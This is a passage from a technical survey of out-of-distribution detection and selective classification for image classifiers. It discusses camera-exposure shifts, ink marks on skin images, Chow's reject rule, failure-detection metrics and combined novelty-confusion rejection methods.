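The team chose 2,000 photographs, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied three camera settings. All three settings can brighten a picture, but a higher ISO (the sensor's sensitivity) adds noise, a slower shutter blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus. For the 1,000 test pictures, three values of each setting gave 27 combinations, so the two lighting conditions produced 54 versions of each picture. The camera also took five shots on automatic exposure in each condition. The full collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

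Accuracy depended heavily on the settings:

| Network | Original pictures (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | All manual settings (%) | Best manual setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

With the lights on, ResNet-50 classified only 4.5% of photographs correctly at its five worst camera settings. A person couldn't easily have predicted which settings would cause trouble. People could easily make out some photographs from the worst settings, while some from the best settings looked too pale to make out.

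The low accuracy under automatic exposure may not carry over to ordinary scenes, because a glowing screen in a dark room is an unusual subject for a camera. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen doesn't capture how light falls on solid objects.

The photographs also show that digital corruptions are a poor substitute for camera changes. Training ResNet-50 with elaborate digital distortions raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 49.1%. When the team instead replaced half the training pictures with recaptured photographs, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose to 55.8%. A detector's result on ImageNet-C, which supplies part of OpenOOD's restyled set, may therefore poorly predict how it handles a badly exposed photograph.

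### Why one label does not fit every photograph

Full-spectrum tests would count all of ImageNet-ES as familiar, while some other studies count all covariate shift as OOD. Baek and colleagues reject both conventions. With an EfficientNet classifier, several detectors clearly separated the original pictures from textures, which belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. But the scores for ImageNet-ES spanned the whole range between the two groups, so a threshold would produce many errors whether testers labeled the entire set familiar or OOD.

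The accuracy figures are better evidence that the labels are wrong than the spread-out scores, which could result from flaws in the detectors. A single "familiar" label covers settings at which ResNet-50 is right about 80% of the time and settings at which it is nearly always wrong. Some frames have also lost the features that identify the object. An almost black photograph of a dog looks the same as an almost black photograph of a car, so no classifier could recover the label from it, even though "dog" is still correct for the scene.

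Baek and colleagues therefore adopt a definition proposed by Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao, which amounts to failure detection, in that the detector should reject whatever the model gets wrong. The older scores did better by this standard. Across the 54 conditions, average softmax confidence rose and fell with accuracy, as did ODIN, a refinement of it. ReAct, ASH and ViM tracked accuracy less well. ViM's familiarity scores even rose as accuracy approached zero.

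On five sets of new classes, ViM did better than the other four detectors, so the ranking depended on the kind of shift. In the supplement, Baek and colleagues repeated the tests with three more networks. ViM and ASH again did worst on ImageNet-ES, but ViM's advantage on new classes disappeared with a ResNet-18.

They attribute ViM's failure to what it measures. ViM gives a high strangeness score to a picture whose features contain a large component that is absent from the training data. A badly exposed photograph mostly contains familiar features in unusual proportions, so this component stays small. However, the network is usually unsure about such a photograph, and softmax confidence reflects that uncertainty.

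This result complicates the findings from ImageNet-OOD. Together, the two studies suggest that ViM can refuse drawings that the classifier labels correctly and accept photographs that the classifier mislabels, although the studies used different networks and thresholds.

### Taking another photograph instead of refusing

The same group later used confidence to choose the camera setting. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, present a system called Lens, which photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. If $x_{s,p}$ is the picture of scene $s$ at setting $p$, Lens chooses

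$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \max_{k} \; p_k(x_{s,p})$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. The team had first compared confidence with four OOD scores (ViM, ASH, ReAct and nearest neighbour) on three networks. The OOD scores of correctly and wrongly classified photographs overlapped, while confidence separated them better.

Further tests used 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light, taken under six lighting arrangements. Lens improved accuracy by up to 47.58% and could capture its candidate pictures in 0.16 seconds. It offers an alternative to refusal when the system controls its camera and a better setting exists. It doesn't help with new classes. If a cat-and-dog classifier used Lens to photograph a car, it would keep whichever photograph made it most confident in one of the two wrong answers.

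Collecting such photographs is slow, so *ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026) trained a model to imitate individual lighting and camera conditions from as few as 200 real images per condition.

### Coloured marks on medical and industrial images

Camera settings alter the whole picture, but many real changes affect only part of it. For instance, doctors draw on skin with a pen before photographing a mole, or place a coloured chart beside it. Neither changes whether the mole is benign or malignant, so both are covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors flag images with these additions.

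The title of Anthony and colleagues' paper refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people more often notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. Anthony and colleagues report that detectors similarly find a subtle mark more easily when its colour is close to that of the part of the image that matters for the classifier's task. Researchers usually assume the opposite, that inputs are harder to detect the more closely they resemble the training data.

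The team labelled the marks in 11,355 images from public datasets by colour. They tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, with 3,795 settings in all. For the skin tests, they trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, using only images without ink, rulers or charts. The average lesion was reddish brown, so they classed red ink as similar and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. Red, orange and yellow charts also counted as similar. These are some of the AUROCs (in per cent) for a ResNet-18, averaged over 25 training runs:

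| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Charts of similar colour | Charts of other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| ViM | 75.3 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 64.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |

The paper's headline figure compares only red and black ink. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red. If that difference is relative, the AUROC for black would be about 59%. Across ink and charts, methods that use features from inside the network lost an average of 7.1 points on dissimilar colours, while methods based mainly on the network's output lost 1.5.

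The large difference for ink depends on only 22 images with red ink alone, compared with 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. The small p-value that Anthony and colleagues report comes from comparing 25 training runs on the same images, so it doesn't account for the chance that those 22 images are unusual. They also chose the best network layer separately for each type of mark, which a hospital could do only if it already had examples of that mark. At some layers, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black.

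The chart results are based on many more images, with 947 in similar colours and 1,186 in other colours, but the differences for the detectors in the table are only one or two points.

### Changing only the colour

Images with red charts might differ from images with blue ones in other ways, such as the clinic that took them. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts by shifting the average red, green and blue values within each one, leaving its texture and the rest of the image unchanged. When they turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, the AUROC rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. This is better evidence than the red-ink result that colour matters, although the effect is much smaller.

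Another experiment changed the part of the image that matters for the task. The team trained one set of networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as large bright areas, on ordinary chest X-rays, and another set on copies in which they had darkened the heart. They then added a bright or dark square, covering 1% of the image, to the test X-rays. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones by an average of 6.31% for networks trained on bright hearts, but detected dark squares better by 4.28% for those trained on dark hearts. Darkening the hearts had made dark areas more common in the training data, so by the usual assumption dark squares should have become harder to detect.

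On pills and metal nuts, ink counted as an unseen kind of defect and therefore as semantic shift. The nearest-neighbour score again did better when the ink was similar in colour to the object. On pills, it reached 93.3% with similar ink and 86.2% with dissimilar ink. But there were only 18 inked pills and 16 inked nuts, and the two inks on the nuts were almost equally far from the nuts' own colour.

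These experiments show that detectors do not flag every unusual appearance. The skin networks' training images contained no ink, yet some detectors were much better at finding one colour of ink than another. Missing ink can be harmful, because purple ink lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9. This is one reason Anthony and colleagues want detectors to flag some covariate shifts.

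The classifier's focus may not cause the whole effect. Some detectors that don't use the lesion classifier, such as Deep SVDD, also did worse on dissimilar colours. These detectors had never learned to tell malignant from benign lesions, so in their case the overall colours of the skin images may be the cause.

### Directions in which the training images already vary

Anthony and colleagues propose a mechanism for the feature-based methods. If $v_k$ are the main directions of variation in the features and $\lambda_k$ the variances along them, the Mahalanobis score can be written as

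$$S(x) = \min_c \sum_k \frac{\left(v_k^\top (h(x)-\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A deviation of 6 in a direction with variance 9 adds 36/9 = 4 to the score, which is less than the 9 added by a deviation of 3 in a direction with variance 1. An unusual ink colour will therefore barely change the score if it moves the features mainly in directions where ordinary skin images already vary a lot.

The team tested this idea by measuring how well each direction separated marks of similar colour from marks of dissimilar colour. Directions with more variance tended to separate the two groups better (rank correlation 0.47), so the mechanism probably explains part of the effect.

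They then removed the five directions that were most sensitive to colour. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the new features are

$$h_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

The team found the directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink:

| Detector | Red ink, before and after (%) | Other ink, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 → 77.5 | 63.6 → 75.8 |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1 → 75.3 | 52.9 → 74.5 |
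| Negative Aware Norm | 75.6 → 75.3 | 48.5 → 76.8 |
| XOOD-M | 80.8 → 68.5 | 63.9 → 61.0 |

The difference between colours nearly vanished for Mahalanobis and for two methods that use the size of a network's features, FeatureNorm and Negative Aware Norm, but XOOD-M got worse on both groups. Removing ten directions instead of five cut the Mahalanobis AUROC for red ink to 53.7%.

The method needs examples of coloured marks to identify the directions. Li and colleagues found that directions chosen to help with one set of out-of-distribution images could worsen results on another. Here, directions chosen using charts also helped with ink, but both are coloured marks on the same kind of photograph.

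Colour augmentation, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation during training, gave mixed results. A light version raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 85.6% for red ink and 70.9% for other colours, so red ink remained easier to detect. With softmax confidence, the same training made red ink harder to detect than other colours (63.5% against 71.8%). A heavy version lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

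### Detecting a change of appearance for its own sake

Some users want to know when the source of their images has changed, even if the classifier still works, so that they can spot AI-generated pictures or a failing sensor. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested how well existing detectors do this without labelled examples of the change. They used a vision transformer and four sets of pictures of ImageNet classes, including the AI-generated pictures in GenImage. All the changed pictures count as out-of-distribution (OOD) in this test.

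| Detector | ImageNet-V2 (%) | GenImage (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.5 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| Energy | 54.3 | 53.2 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.3 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| ViM | 57.9 | 56.0 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| DisCoPatch (supervised) | 90.6 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 77.7 |

Without labelled examples, the detectors could barely identify the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 or the generated pictures as different. This supports the earlier suspicion that ImageNet-V2 makes full-spectrum results look better than they are for drawings and corrupted photographs. Anomaly detection methods did no better on ImageNet-V2, scoring between 50% and 55%, although PaDiM reached 85.6% on corrupted photographs. DisCoPatch, which learns from labelled examples of changed images, did far better on ImageNet-V2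 and GenImage but worse than ViM on ImageNet-R.

The measured size of a change also depends on the layer of the network. In a middle layer, corrupted photographs were farther from ordinary ones than the pictures in ImageNet-R were (cosine distances of 0.065 to 0.074, against 0.037). In the last layer, ImageNet-R was at a distance of 0.344, farther than every level of corruption except the most severe. The distance comparison in *ImageNet-OOD* might therefore have given a different result with features from another layer.

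Gabetni and colleagues then gave their own method, S-PUNA, more information by supplying a set of ordinary images and an unlabelled pool of ordinary and changed ones. S-PUNA starts with the pool images closest to the ordinary set and those farthest from it, labels their neighbours step by step, and then trains a classifier on the labelled images. Its average AUROC was 97.9% on ImageNet-V2 and GenImage and 98.5% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. When only 5% of the images in the pool were changed ones, the average over all four sets was still 91.6%.

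Like the guarantees for PQ learning, this approach relies on unlabelled inputs from where the system is used. It was much less reliable at detecting changes that those inputs didn't include. After S-PUNA learned from corrupted photographs, its AUROC was 62.8% for detecting ImageNet-V2 and 56.8% for detecting generated pictures.

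## Studies that count wrong predictions instead of kinds of shift

Some users want to know about a change of appearance for its own sake, but most want to avoid wrong answers. Several research teams therefore label each test picture by whether the classifier gets it right, regardless of the kind of shift.

### Three positions on what to refuse

Jingkang Yang, Zhou and Liu, who introduced full-spectrum detection, and Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenOOD v1.5, hold that a system should answer under covariate shift and refuse only new classes. Their position also has the practical advantage that every team can test its detector against the same answer key, because whether a picture shows a taught class doesn't depend on the classifier. A key based on the classifier's mistakes changes with every new network.

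Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, hold that a system should refuse whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong. They point out that answering every restyled input assumes the classifier gets all of them right, and refusing every one assumes it gets all of them wrong. Usually it gets some right and some wrong. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-R and 24% of a set of sketches, while a CLIP network of similar design correctly labelled 61% and 36%. The ResNet-50 may therefore need to refuse a drawing that the CLIP network should answer.

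Anthony and colleagues, who tested detectors on ink marks, argue that some covariate shifts should trigger a refusal even when the classifier's answer happens to be right. Ink can hide the visual cues that a diagnosis depends on, which makes the task ill-posed even though the label "benign" or "malignant" still applies. They add that privacy rules often prevent hospitals from collecting training images of every such mark, so classifiers cannot be relied on to learn to handle them. Accuracy fell under purple and black ink, which supports their concern. But across ink colours, the size of the fall correlated only weakly with how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink (r = 0.39), so a flag from that detector is a poor guide to how much the ink reduces accuracy.

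The second and third positions are closer than they seem. Suppose ink completely hides 100 moles, half of them benign, and the classifier guesses and gets 50 right. By Averly and Chao's criterion, a detector should accept those 50 and refuse the rest, but no detector could do this because nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. Anthony and colleagues would refuse all 100. The disagreement disappears if the detector judges each picture by its probability of error, which is 50% for all of them, instead of by whether the classifier got it right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based landing, comes close to this by defining a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

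### Chow's rule

How high the probability of error has to be depends on what errors and refusals cost. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system's answer to input $x$ is wrong, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c_r$ the cost of a refusal. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of $p(x)\,c_e$, and refusing costs $c_r$ for certain, so refusing is cheaper when

$$p(x) > \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

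Under *Chow's rule*, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces to work by Chow from 1970, a system refuses an input when the expected harm from a wrong answer is greater than the harm from refusing. If an error is ten times as bad as having a person check a picture, the system should refuse whenever the chance of an error is above 10%.

A classifier might receive 900 restyled pictures of classes it was taught and 100 pictures of new classes, with the same penalties of 10 points for a wrong answer and 1 point for a refusal. It gets every new-class picture wrong, so answering those adds 1,000 points and refusing them adds 100. Refusing the restyled pictures adds 900 points. Answering them adds 2,700 points if the classifier is 70% accurate on them, because it makes 270 errors, but only 450 if it is 95% accurate.

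| Policy | Total cost at 70% accuracy | Total cost at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 3,700 | 1,450 |
| Refuse only new classes | 2,800 | 550 |
| Refuse new classes and restyled pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuse exactly the pictures the classifier gets wrong | 370 | 145 |

Refusing only new classes is the better of the two middle policies only if accuracy on restyled pictures is above 90%. The penalties in this example are invented, but the choice of policy does depend on accuracy. Two developers with the same drawings and the same penalties can need opposite policies because their classifiers differ in accuracy on restyled pictures.

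A system can't achieve the result in the last row in practice, but it can do better than treating all restyled pictures alike. Suppose that, at 70% accuracy, 500 of the restyled pictures have a 4% chance of error and the other 400 have a 62.5% chance, which again makes 270 errors. Answering the first group gives a penalty of 200 and refusing the second gives 400, for a total of 600, compared with 900 for refusing all the restyled pictures.

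Chow's rule can also be stated in terms of distributions. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) describes an ideal source of inputs, which is the real source reweighted towards inputs on which the model's expected loss is low. Refusing inputs that are much rarer in the ideal source than in the real one is equivalent to Chow's rule. Calling an input "outside the distribution" can therefore be useful if the distribution describes what the model does well, instead of what its training set contained.

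### Errors that a perfect OOD detector would miss

Refusing unfamiliar inputs is an indirect way to prevent errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how well a perfect detector of such inputs would work. They used three collections of small images as familiar data. Each collection had nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of digitally altered pictures and three of adversarial attacks (slight changes designed to fool a classifier). They used two networks for each collection, for a total of 54 scenarios. To simulate a perfect detector, they refused every picture from the OOD set and accepted every picture from the familiar one.

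When the OOD pictures showed new classes, every refusal was justified, but in the median scenario the perfect detector still let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary pictures of taught classes. On altered and attacked pictures, the detector missed more errors and refused many pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

The 7% figure depends on how common new classes are in the test, and they may be much rarer in use. If one input in 100 shows a new class and the classifier mislabels 5% of the rest, it makes 595 errors in 10,000 inputs. A perfect new-class detector would catch 100 of these, or 17%. How much this matters depends on the harm each error does. Mistaking a new disease for a familiar one, for example, may do more harm than confusing two familiar ones.

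Guérin and colleagues also object that OOD has no clear boundary. In one of their examples, a network's accuracy was 94% on CIFAR-10 pictures and fell to 80%, 55% and 38% as they made the pictures brighter. No brightness level clearly marks the start of a new distribution, but it is easy to check whether each prediction is right on labelled test data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a detector's threshold, adopts their standard for this reason. It also notes that classifiers usually get some of their training pictures wrong.

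Developers normally fit a detector on the network's whole training set, so it learns to accept pictures like those the network mislabels. One of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple detector on only the pictures the network labelled correctly. Averaged over the 54 scenarios, it caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and about 68% of its refusals were justified, as before.

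### Which scores find wrong answers

Averly and Chao tested five scores on ImageNet classifiers that differed in size, design and training. They used four sets of restyled pictures and eight sets of new classes, and chose each threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. For every classifier, softmax confidence was the best score for finding ordinary photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. It was also generally the best for separating right from wrong answers on restyled pictures. No score was consistently best on new classes.

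Averly and Chao's way of setting the threshold also affects the results. The usual method accepts 95% of all ordinary photographs, including those the classifier mislabels. The mislabelled photographs tend to have low scores, so accepting them requires a laxer threshold, which lets more new classes through. When Averly and Chao stopped requiring the detector to accept them, it caught more new-class pictures with all five scores. Softmax confidence improved the most and matched the newer scores.

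They also report that the more accurate a classifier is on restyled pictures, the easier it is to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But they measured this with the F1 score, which can rise with accuracy even if the detector accepts every picture. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted pictures that the classifier labelled correctly) and recall (the share of correctly labelled pictures that the detector accepted). A detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy $a$, so its F1 score is $2a/(1+a)$. That is 0.39 for the ResNet-50, which labelled 24% of the sketches correctly, and 0.75 for their largest CLIP network, which labelled 60% correctly.

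*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a metric that accounts for accuracy more explicitly, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The tester sorts the pictures by the classifier's confidence, accepts the top one, then the top two and so on, and averages the error rates among the accepted pictures. If a classifier labels four pictures and its only error ranks third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the error ranks last, the average is 0.063. A classifier can get a lower AURC by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers, and both reduce the number of wrong answers that reach the user.

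Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research communities that had rarely tested their methods against each other. These are some of the results for a vision transformer, as AURC multiplied by 1,000:

| Test pictures | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen subtypes of taught classes (BREEDS) | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| Wildlife photographs under covariate shift | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
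| Tissue images under covariate shift | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 classes as new | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers, with some digits left out of training | 147 | 146 | 124 |

The first four rows involve only taught classes, and softmax confidence is best or nearly best in each. In the last two rows, where new classes appear, the Mahalanobis score is best. Jaeger and colleagues left mislabelled familiar pictures out of the new-class tests to keep the focus on new classes, so those two rows don't show how the scores would do if both kinds of error occurred together. No other method in the study beat the softmax baselines over the full range of shifts.

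They also found a numerical fault that may have made softmax confidence look worse in earlier work. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a probability very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1, and pictures with this value can't be ranked against each other. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ordinary 32-bit precision caused this for 82% of pictures. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%.

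### Why the order of the detectors reverses

Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, scored the same detectors on both goals, using its new-class pictures in every test. The figures are average AUROCs in per cent over 13 networks:

| Detector | New classes, with ordinary photographs | Failures, with ordinary photographs | Failures, with corrupted photographs | Failures, with ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
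| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 76.1 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 65.9 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 52.7 |

The maximum logit is 0.7 points ahead of softmax confidence at detecting new classes but 2.8 points behind at detecting failures. This seems odd, because a detector should flag new classes under both goals. To explain it, Yang and colleagues compared how the two scores rank three groups of pictures. The scores ranked new classes almost identically, and softmax confidence was slightly better at ranking correctly classified photographs as familiar. The maximum logit's lead came from ranking misclassified photographs as more familiar.

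If the classifier has accuracy $a$ on ordinary photographs, the AUROC for new classes is a weighted average

$$A_{\text{new}} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the AUROCs for separating new classes from correctly labelled and from mislabelled photographs. A detector can raise $A_{\text{new}}$ by raising $A_{\text{wrong}}$, which means accepting more of the classifier's errors. In failure detection, the same behaviour lowers the result.

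The formulas for the two scores may explain why this happens. If a photograph's two highest logits are 10 and 9.5 and the rest are far lower, softmax confidence is only 62%, but the maximum logit is the same as for a photograph whose two highest logits are 10 and 2. The classifier could easily choose the wrong one of the two classes, even though the photograph contains nothing new.

The studies disagree about the detector ReAct. Guérin and colleagues found that its benefit was clearest when they counted failures, but on ImageNet-OOD its failure AUROC was only 65.7%, over 20 points below that of softmax confidence. The two teams used different data and networks. Guérin and colleagues also compared detectors at each one's best threshold, whereas AUROC covers all thresholds.

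### Rules that combine both reasons to refuse

An answer can be wrong because the classifier confuses two taught classes or because the input belongs to neither. Let $e(x)$ be the chance of an error if the input belongs to a taught class, and $q(x)$ the chance that it belongs to a new one. Every answer to a new-class input is wrong, so the total probability of error is

$$p(x) = q(x) + (1 - q(x))\,e(x)$$

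If $q$ is 7% and $e$ is 4%, the total is 10.7%. With penalties of 1 and 10, the system should refuse, even though neither reason would be enough on its own.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a more general rule that allows different costs for the two kinds of error. The system should refuse when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} > \varepsilon_1$$

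In this rule, $r(x)$ is the expected loss from confusing taught classes, $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, and $p_O(x)$ and $p_I(x)$ are the probabilities (or densities) of the input under the OOD and familiar sources. The loss is $\varepsilon_1$ for refusing a familiar input, $\varepsilon_2$ for answering an OOD input, and $\varepsilon_3$ for refusing an OOD input. With $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_3 = 1$, $\varepsilon_2 = 10$ and $r(x) = 10\,e(x)$, the rule matches Chow's rule for the total probability of error. If the loss for answering a new-class input is 50 instead of 10, the system should refuse when the chance of a new class exceeds 2%, even if it would never confuse the taught classes.

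Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form from a fixed limit on refusals. They show that it reduces to Chow's rule if new classes have no weight, and to ordinary OOD detection if confusions between the classes the system was trained on have no weight.

Both papers conclude that a system needs two scores, one for confusion and one for novelty. Franc and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. They required a detector to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. A confusion score alone could not meet this requirement. A novelty score alone met it with an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it accepted, and a combination of two scores reduced this rate to 13.3%.

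Neither rule solves the problem of the drawn dog, however. Both refuse any input $x$ that the familiar source never produces ($p_I(x) = 0$). If the familiar source is a set of photographs, they refuse every drawing, no matter how accurate the classifier is on drawings. To avoid this, the developer has to include drawings in the familiar source, and needs to know how accurate the classifier is on them to calculate $r(x)$.

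### Whether a system can estimate its own chance of error

One objection to Chow's rule is that it needs the probability of an error, which is hardest to estimate on unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues show that softmax confidence can fail even when the classifier has learned its training data perfectly, because softmax divides all the probability among the classes in that data.

Suppose that pictures like the first one below turn out to be foxes half the time, while pictures like the second are never foxes:

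| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Softmax confidence in "cat" | Chance that "cat" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 45% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| Second picture | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs gives both pictures the same confidence, because 45 out of 50 and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, so no confidence threshold can refuse the first and accept the second. Narasimhan and colleagues add that the maximum logit can also fail, because it contains no information about the out-of-distribution source either.

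The experiments support the objection. In the ImageNet-OOD comparison, the failure AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 86.9% with ordinary photographs to 76.1% with ImageNet-R. In Averly and Chao's results, the ResNet-50 accepted 65.7% of the sketches at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, but it labelled only 24.1% of all the sketches correctly. Even if it accepted every sketch it got right, it also accepted and mislabelled at least 41.6% of all the sketches, which is more than half of its errors on them. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a classifier had mislabelled them with high confidence, it got nothing right and still accepted 81.5%. That selection makes ImageNet-A an extreme test, but the sketches were not chosen that way.

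These failures do not make novelty scores a better guide. On the ImageNet-R test, the nearest-neighbour score had a failure AUROC of 52.7%, barely above chance, and the Mahalanobis score reached 58.4%. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the classifier's stated confidence, but the chance of error can still be the reason to refuse.

Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities, not just a good ranking. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about a group of drawings but gets only 60% of them right. If refusing costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 10, the expected cost of an answer appears to be 0.5, so the classifier answers, but the true expected cost is 4. A developer can detect this problem by labelling a sample of drawings from the place where the classifier is used and comparing its accuracy with its confidence. This is impossible for changes that nobody has foreseen, so an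 unfamiliar style can still be a reason for caution, because nobody has measured the classifier's accuracy under those conditions.

### Training a classifier to refuse both kinds of error

In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) tried to make a classifier's confidence more reliable under changes of both appearance and meaning. They wanted the classifier to accept restyled inputs that it labels correctly, and to refuse restyled inputs that it mislabels and inputs from new classes.

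They left the original network unchanged and trained two small add-ons. For a layer with weights $W$, an add-on contributes the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. One add-on learns from distorted copies of the training pictures, on which it should make the same predictions as on the originals (a method called AugMix). The other learns from unrelated pictures through outlier exposure. Zhu and Zhang then merged the two sets of changes:

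$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{cov}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{sem}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, both add-ons count equally. A user can move $\alpha$ towards 0 if the main worry is corrupted pictures, or towards 1 if it is new classes. Neither change requires retraining the network.

They tested the result on mixtures of corrupted pictures and new classes, with 15 types of corruption and six sets of new classes. These are average results with CIFAR-100 as the training data:

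| Method | AURC × 1,000, mild corruption | AURC × 1,000, stronger corruption | AUROC (%), mild | AUROC (%), stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 163.7 | 279.1 | 83.0 | 76.7 |
| Outlier exposure add-on | 147.4 | 259.4 | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| AugMix add-on | 141.2 | 177.7 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Both add-ons (TrustLoRA) | 129.6 | 172.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

Under stronger corruption, AugMix alone achieved most of the fall in AURC. It is designed to make a classifier more robust, so much of the benefit probably came from preventing errors rather than refusing them. The AUROC figures show that the ranking also improved. All four methods still did worse as corruption increased, which is further evidence that errors are harder to recognise on heavily changed inputs.

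The two aims also interfered with each other. When Zhu and Zhang fine-tuned a network with outlier exposure, it became worse at detecting its own errors on corrupted pictures. They suggest that the training methods conflict because one moves corrupted pictures closer to their classes while the other pushes new classes away, and the two groups often overlap. Separate add-ons, meant to avoid this conflict, beat training the whole network on both aims at once under mild corruption (129.6 against 138.9, where lower is better) but did slightly worse at the next level (149.1 against 142.7). The tests on ImageNet pictures used only one corruption, frost at its mildest, so they show little about larger changes.

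### When the kind of shift still matters

A refusal protects the user from one wrong answer, but it doesn't fix the cause, and the remedy depends on the kind of shift. Suppose a kennel's cat-and-dog classifier refuses 500 pictures in a week. If 400 come from a camera with a dirty lens, someone should clean the lens. If they come from a permanent replacement camera whose pictures are clear but look different, the developer can label some of them and retrain the classifier. If 60 pictures show foxes and the kennel now takes in foxes, the developer needs to add a class, because retraining on cats and dogs can't produce the answer "fox". Yang and colleagues similarly defend new-class detection as a way to collect data for systems that keep learning.

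When the system refuses a picture, it often doesn't need to determine whether the appearance or the meaning has changed. A person can sort the refused pictures later, with more time and with information the classifier lacks, such as which camera took each one. But that person sees only the refused pictures. If the classifier confidently labels foxes as dogs, nobody will discover that foxes have started to appear unless someone also checks a sample of its answers.

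The kind of shift matters when a system refuses an input if the consequences differ or if different people should handle the input. A hospital might retake a blurred scan but send a scan with signs of an unknown disease to a specialist. A system that uses only a single score for the chance of error can't send each scan to the right place, even if it correctly refuses both.

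## Trials of methods meant to react to meaning and tolerate style

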